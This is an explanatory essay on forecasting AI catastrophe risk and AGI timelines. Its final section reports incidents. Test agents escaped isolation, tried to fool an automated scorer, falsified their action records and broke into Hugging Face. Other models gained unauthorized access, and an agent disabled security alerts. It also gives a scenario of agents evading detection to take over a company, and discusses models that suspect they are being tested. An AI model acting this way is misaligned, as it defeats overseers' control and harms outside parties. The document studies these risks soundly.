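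Destruction requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is the product of their failure probabilities, each assuming that the earlier safeguards have failed. The two plateaus determine whether extremely powerful AI ever exists, and alignment and oversight determine the risk of destruction if it does. The table shows these two parts separately for the philosophers' own examples.

| Chance that each safeguard works, in the order above | Extremely powerful AI exists | Conditional risk | Humanity is destroyed |
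|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for each | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50% for each | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 10% for each | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%, and that anyone who disagrees has to be unreasonably confident about survival. But giving each safeguard a 53% chance of working puts the total risk just under 5%, and giving each a 70% chance puts it at 0.8%. Neither 53% nor 70% looks wildly confident. Such numbers are harder to defend for the later safeguards, because a world that has failed to agree on a ban may also be bad at oversight.

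Their estimates also cover a few thousand years, which gives oversight much longer to fail. A 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year adds up to 86% over 2,000 years but only 2% over twenty. So oversight could be almost certain to fail eventually and still be quite likely to hold until the mid-2040s. Their definition of destruction also differs from Christiano's takeover. It includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but a world that AI governs while leaving people much personal freedom counts as survival.

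Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for catastrophe to happen, and Cappelen and colleagues list what could prevent it. In both cases catastrophe happens only if every item on the list turns out badly, so each added item lowers the estimate. But Carlsmith's estimate will be too low if he has missed a route to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues' estimate will be too high if they have missed a route to survival.

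*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) works through eleven claims, collected by the newsletter Doom Debates, that could each undermine the case for doom. Robins, a blogger who says he has no special technical expertise, gives a 15% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040, 30% that intelligence brings moral goodness, and 50% that AI won't try to conquer the universe. Some of these claims overlap, since a morally good AI presumably wouldn't try to conquer anything. Another claim, that peace will follow once people learn to align superintelligence, isn't a separate way to survive, because it helps only if people do learn to align it.

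Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, rejects the structure that both methods share. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he calls the 5% estimate much too low. One of his reasons is that many conditions must all hold for humanity to survive, rather than for catastrophe to occur. If four safeguards each independently have a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25% when any one of them is enough and 94% when humanity needs all four.

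### The case for near-certainty

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares set out their full argument that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

They begin with how developers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI's behavior improves, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers. An AI trained this way may end up pursuing something that merely coincided with good behavior during training. The authors compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception.

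They argue that a superintelligence with unintended goals would have little use for humans, would have many uses for the resources humans need, and would win any conflict. They compare humanity to a beginner playing a strong chess program, who can predict the loss without being able to predict the moves.

Finally, they expect ordinary engineering to fail, because engineers usually learn from mistakes, but people would not survive a failed attempt to control a superintelligence. Developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, and those methods then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough.

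Yudkowsky and Soares don't commit to a date in the book, and they treat the outcome as much easier to predict than its timing. They call for an international ban because they don't know how much time is left. Their near-certainty is conditional on someone building superintelligence. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they object to giving a single P(doom). A high number could mean that the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, or that it can but won't, and readers who assume the first may stop trying. They also correct Hinton, who had put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, which they call "an insane degree of confidence".

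Many critics accept that the danger is real but reject the near-certainty. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2025 that the comparison with evolution is weak, because developers can observe an AI in many situations, choose its training and look inside it. Carlsmith had made a similar point in 2021 about the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. He noted that people can shape much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. MacAskill also argued that an AI with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily aim to take over. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, wrote that the argument about having only one try assumes a sudden jump in ability, and that the book does little to defend this assumption. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of systems almost as capable as the dangerous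 ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even gradual progress eventually produces the first AI able to defeat humanity, and that no earlier test fully reproduces that situation. This is a good reason to expect danger, but it isn't enough to justify near-certainty. If the argument depends on four claims and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the risk of catastrophe once powerful AI exists is 66%. Reaching 95% takes almost 99% confidence in each claim. The alternative is to show that there are many separate routes to disaster, so that blocking one makes little difference.

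### Bates's distributions

These estimates all use a single number for each step, even when the person giving it is very unsure. Bates, who has a background in health economics, wanted to see what happens when the calculation includes the whole spread of opinion. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of aliens in a universe that seems likely to contain many.

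For each of the six steps, Bates's model picks one of the survey answers at random, then multiplies the six picks to get one possible level of risk. When this is repeated 5,000 times, about half of the results are below 3%, and around 5% are 50% or higher. The geometric mean, an average that gives very small values much more influence than an ordinary average does, is 1.6%.

The results are lopsided because a high probability at one step in a chain can't cancel a low one at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the total.

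The probability of catastrophe does not fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, because the ordinary average in Bates's simulations stays high, at around 15%. For someone who doesn't know which world they live in, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average of the risks across the possible worlds. If nine of ten equally likely worlds have a 1% risk and one has a 90% risk, that average is 9.9%, although the typical world has a 1% risk and the geometric mean is 1.6%. Bates acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% is the fair betting figure, and prefers to say that humanity more likely than not lives in a world where the risk is below 3%.

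Even that conclusion assumes the steps are unrelated. The random picks can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containing a dangerous AI. If the same people worry about every step, or if the same facts make every step more likely, the real distribution has more weight at high risks. Bates calls the method extremely brittle in this respect. The model also assumes that only one AGI matters, although containing the first does not guarantee containing the next. And the respondents chose to answer a survey about AI risk, so the spread of their opinions may be a poor guide to the true risk.

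The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures. When Bates used only the self-described experts' estimates, or numbers adapted from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the simulated worlds still had a risk below 3%. In the survey, experts gave a 76% chance that an AGI with the power to do great damage would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents. That step explains nearly all of the difference between the two groups' totals, and it closely matches the fifth step in Carlsmith's argument, on which Thorstad and Kokotajlo disagreed widely.

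### Where a date has to come from

None of these arguments gives a date for catastrophe. Carlsmith chose 2070 only as a cutoff, so that many readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

A high conditional risk implies a high chance of catastrophe within two decades only if powerful AI is likely to arrive in that time. Of the two forecasters in the previous section, A gives powerful AI a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2030, and B gives it 5%. If catastrophe follows without delay, A's forecast and Carlsmith's conditional risk of 8% give a 4% chance of catastrophe by then. B's forecast and a conditional risk of 95% give 4.75%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can therefore be about as worried about 2030 as someone who thinks humanity would very probably survive it. If A and B exchanged conditional risks, their probabilities would be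 47.5% and 0.4%.

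## Measurement and modelling: when powerful AI will arrive

Most recent arguments for an early arrival date start from the **task time horizon**, a measurement tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

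### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. A simple version of the curve is

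p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success, which is always shorter. If b were 1, it would be a quarter of h, so a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of under seven hours.

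The horizon describes how hard a task is, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

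METR built this measure on self-contained tasks whose answers a computer can check. The people who set the human times had never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart to suggest AI will soon replace much of the world's knowledge work, which is a much larger claim than the tasks can support.

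By early 2026 there were also few test tasks left that the best models failed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's November update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

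### Extending the trend

If the doubling time d stays constant, a model with horizon h will reach a longer horizon H after

d × log₂(H/h).

It takes 2.6 doublings to get from 27 hours to a work month (167 hours) and 6.2 to get to a work year (2,000 hours). The table counts forward from November 2026, using both the current doubling time and the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025.

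| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work month | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One work year | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |

The doubling time matters more than the starting point. If the true horizon today is half of METR's figure, every date is later by only one doubling time. The horizon grew from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months since March 2025, which is a doubling every 4.2 months. That is slightly slower than METR's fitted trend and would put the work-year horizon in early 2029.

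None of these is a date for catastrophe, or even for powerful AI. A model with a work-year horizon could still fail half the time on well-specified software tasks, and might be far from matching experts in most kinds of work.

### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

The best-known forecast built on this trend is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, describes it as a story with different endings, accompanied by appendices of numerical forecasts. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. The authors have said this was faster than their median forecasts but close to what most of them considered the single most likely date. The model behind the forecast gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the work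 of the best programmers. Lifland, one of the authors, put his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to have missed some obstacles.

One of the model's methods extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. In some runs every doubling took the same amount of time, while in others each took 10% less time than the one before. The reasoning for the faster doublings was that a person who can do a ten-year project can probably do a twenty-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills.

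In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its strongest objection was to the accelerating curve. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 45 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. The forecast arrival date also hardly depends on how capable AI is today. If a superhuman coder is 16 doublings away, it arrives in about 37 months. Starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter adds ten doublings but only about five months, compared with 45 months if the doubling time were constant.

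titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly, and that the model's assumptions about how much AI was already speeding up research did not match the historical record. With so few data points, many different curves were possible, and a complicated simulation could make the choice among them look better founded than it was.

The criticism of the curve is hard to answer, because assuming that curve nearly fixes the date in advance, and the measurements then have little effect. But the date could still be right, since progress could accelerate for other reasons. Lifland accepted several of titotal's points and revised the model. In December 2025 the group replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which gave later dates, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

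### How the AI Futures Model works

The model calculates how fast AI improves and how much those improvements speed up further research:

1. **Inputs.** Each author enters estimates of how fast computing power and the number of human researchers will grow, and of how much AI already helps programmers. The model combines computing power with better software into "effective compute", the amount of computing power that would produce the same ability without the software improvements.
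2. **The Automated Coder.** This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each author estimates how much effective compute it requires.
3. **Feedback.** AI does a growing share of the coding, and later improves at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Faster research produces better software, which raises effective compute and lets AI do still more of the research. Experiments need computing power, however, so a company with ten times as much programming labor doesn't progress ten times as fast.
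4. **Output.** The model runs many times with different values drawn from the author's ranges. The share of runs that reach a milestone by each date gives the arrival distribution for that author.

At first the authors based the second step on METR's time horizons alone. This left part of the problem titotal had raised, since they could not agree on what horizon an Automated Coder needs or how strongly the trend will accelerate. In August 2026 they added two alternatives, the leading AI company's revenue and "coding uplift" (how many times faster programmers work with AI). They prefer uplift because it is easier to estimate how much of it is required.

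Kokotajlo, for example, estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. For uplift minus one to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027, though employees may overestimate how much AI helps them.

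The August version also allows time for companies to retrain their models before new algorithms take effect, which makes very fast progress less likely. It corrects another mistake in the old version, which treated today's pace as if humans had achieved it alone and then added AI's help again when projecting forward.

### How the authors' dates moved

The forecasters adjust the model's results before giving their own estimates. In August, for example, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for obstacles that might be missing from the model.

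The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human team working without AI.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
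| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first shift mainly to new METR data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months. Their median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

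The forecasts changed little in August but sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is what powerful AI means here, arrives before 2028. That is much earlier than forecaster A's 50% chance by the end of 2030 and the dates from researcher surveys and forecasting panels.

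All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so the same authors' unconditional dates would be later.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

The main reason for the November shift was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them.

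METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, as reported in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

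METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the increase, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that, in informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. It also cautioned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional.

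Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, close to the 1.72 that comes from counting 80% of the extra 0.9. Before the report, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group then kept only the runs that matched this speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May gave a later date. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

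The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because several depend on the same data from Anthropic. Keeping only the matching runs also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. If the true speed-up is 1.2, the group has discarded the runs that best describe the present. The measurement is still a good reason to move the forecasts earlier, but perhaps by less than the group did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

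METR has struggled to measure the effect of AI on research more directly. It used to ask developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it, but its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this no longer works well. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to help. Many also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task takes.

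METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by giving every participant the same task and a randomly assigned AI model. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task and an easily measured result, so it is only limited evidence about research as a whole.

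OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares March with October:

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, with launching training runs at 35%. Researchers may give models different tasks as the models improve, so the figures do not measure ability on a fixed set of tasks.

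So far this help has not greatly accelerated progress in OpenAI's models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the public index, estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, a much smaller increase than the near doubling at Anthropic, although the periods and versions of the index differ. OpenAI's staff said that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people, though one pretraining researcher credited an agent with important suggestions.

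### Reasons to expect later dates

OpenAI's results also suggest that METR's horizons overstate what AI can do on real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the task lengths at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He argues that the gap is growing.

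How fast the horizon is growing depends on the success rate chosen. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two rows of OpenAI's data gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, but the pattern makes sense if agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing often on short ones. Researchers can use such agents productively if they check the work, but they can't yet leave them to run a whole project.

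Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task lengths. METR's testers were new to each project, whereas company staff know their own systems, and Naam notes that this familiarity can make a tenfold difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap at 50% success, with horizons on typical internal company tasks two or three times shorter than METR's. For especially easy-to-check software tasks, it estimates horizons about 20 times longer.

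Even a large gap wouldn't delay arrival for long if both measures grew at the same rate. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or two years at the current pace. Slower growth on tasks that aren't easily checked would delay arrival much more.

There is some evidence for that. Companies train models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can judge success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of these evaluations useful.

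In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Full automation in the AI Futures Model requires research taste, among other abilities, so slow progress on this kind of work would delay the model's later milestones most. However, these results measure current performance, which has risen quickly in the past.

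Limits on computing power could also slow progress. METR's current doubling time implies tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold at the older rate. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that amount up to a hundredfold by diverting computing power from other uses. After that, the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power.

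The November figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet. METR also found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its view several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion.

Slow adoption is more likely to delay AI's economic effects than AI research. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. AI companies face fewer of these obstacles in their own research. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. AI companies could therefore automate much of their research while most offices still use AI for small tasks. But they need revenue or investment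 to pay for new data centers, so weak demand elsewhere could eventually slow research too.

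## Observed incidents and safety tests of current systems

The danger from powerful AI depends partly on whether it pursues goals its developers never intended, and current systems provide some evidence about that. In July 2026, in the most serious publicly known case so far, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

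### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11.

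The agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark. Many of them had tasks that mistakes in the benchmark had made impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

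Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the group. Others tried to falsify the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Basu (2026) reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* that the agents often recognized that hacking a real company was outside their assignment. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

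The investigators relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators' figures for the scale of the incident are probably better supported than their account of motives, which depends on the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI says that the models were tested without the safeguards it uses in its products, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release.

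### OpenAI's response and other incidents

OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company also found evidence that its training may have reinforced the behavior. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

By late August OpenAI had slowed its frontier development to strengthen its safeguards. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

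Other developers have had similar failures on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cases. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This suggests such cases are rare, although only 9.2 million of the transcripts, about 2%, showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

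A configuration mistake made one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) hacking tests impossible to complete. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach the test's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

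### How far an incident should move a forecast

**Bayes' rule** gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds, where a 10% chance of catastrophe is 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if catastrophe isn't coming. If the Hugging Face incident was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, starting odds of 1 to 9 (10%) become 2 to 9 (about 18%). If it was three times as likely, they become 3 to 9 (25%).

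| Starting probability | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 2.9% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 91% |

If two people start with 1% and 50% probabilities of doom and agree on a likelihood ratio of 3 for the incident, they end up at 2.9% and 75%, so they still disagree about doom. A shocking event also doesn't always justify a large update. Someone who was certain that agents would do something like this, whether or not catastrophe was coming, should use a ratio of 1, which leaves their forecast unchanged.

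Applying the ratio again for every new incident would also be a mistake. Four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 would raise a probability of 10% to 64%, but many of the known cases have the same causes, such as training that rewards cheating, impossible tasks and missing safeguards. Once a forecaster has taken those causes into account, another incident of the same kind adds little evidence.

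### Rehearsal or warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, would presumably choose a high ratio. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the incident seemed "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. The figure describes how far she thinks AI behavior has moved, not the probability of takeover.

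Cotra describes how a similar group of agents could go further by setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, then weakening the systems meant to detect it and recruiting newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and of future AI development. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. The July agents made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on the automated scorer. Cotra worries that later agents will hide better, and that this incident may therefore be the last clear warning.

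Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by longtime critics of environmental doom predictions who claim no expertise in AI, interprets the same events very differently. It argues that the agents used tactics they had learned in training, in a poorly secured environment with the usual protections deliberately turned off. It compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

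The point about safeguards is a good reason not to assume that released products would behave the same way. The point about training is less reassuring, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect training to produce behavior that developers didn't want. Finding that it did so here hardly counts against their argument. Not every failure has happened in a test built to provoke one. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, an instruction it had interpreted as covering the alerts too.

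An incident can also lower the risk by prompting people to act. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and Cappelen and colleagues thought an accident might be the most likely route to a ban. There are signs of this reaction. OpenAI slowed down and later paused, and more than 100 companies signed a letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks. According to *DW11's Shortform* (2026), over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development, though no chief executive had signed the request.

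There are also reasons to doubt that warnings will be enough. The signs that OpenAI saw before July did not prevent the attack. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to slow down. The company was then in the middle of the acceleration that METR measured, which shows how much momentum there was to slow but doesn't show that the call failed.

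The same calculation can include both readings. Suppose a forecaster thinks agents are three times as likely to cooperate to deceive their scorer if catastrophe is coming. Suppose they also think people would then be only half as likely to catch the deception early, because a dangerous AI would usually hide it. The combined ratio is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which raises a 10% probability of catastrophe to about 14%. Cotra and the skeptics disagree largely about these two numbers, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate them.

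### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the report. The guide also says that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

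Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment would very likely have been noticed if it were present in nearly all situations. If such misalignment did exist, the report considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the models being neither very capable of hidden action nor badly misaligned.

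In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low as of July 2026. But its best guess was that the main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

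The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had better access for its companion review of the risks from automating AI research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

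When the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it stays low only while those limits last. If task time horizons double every 3.6 months, they nearly doubled between mid-July and October 20, when METR published its review of misalignment. METR's agreement is good evidence that the July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about models built a year or two later.

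### Models that suspect a test

A reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested or changed its behavior as a result, but testers can no longer assume that it would behave the same way in ordinary use.

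Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes a test 99% of the time, while a dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't suspect a test and 95% of the time if it does. If the model never suspects a test, a pass lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. These pass rates are invented, but any test that a dangerous model would probably also pass provides little evidence of safety.

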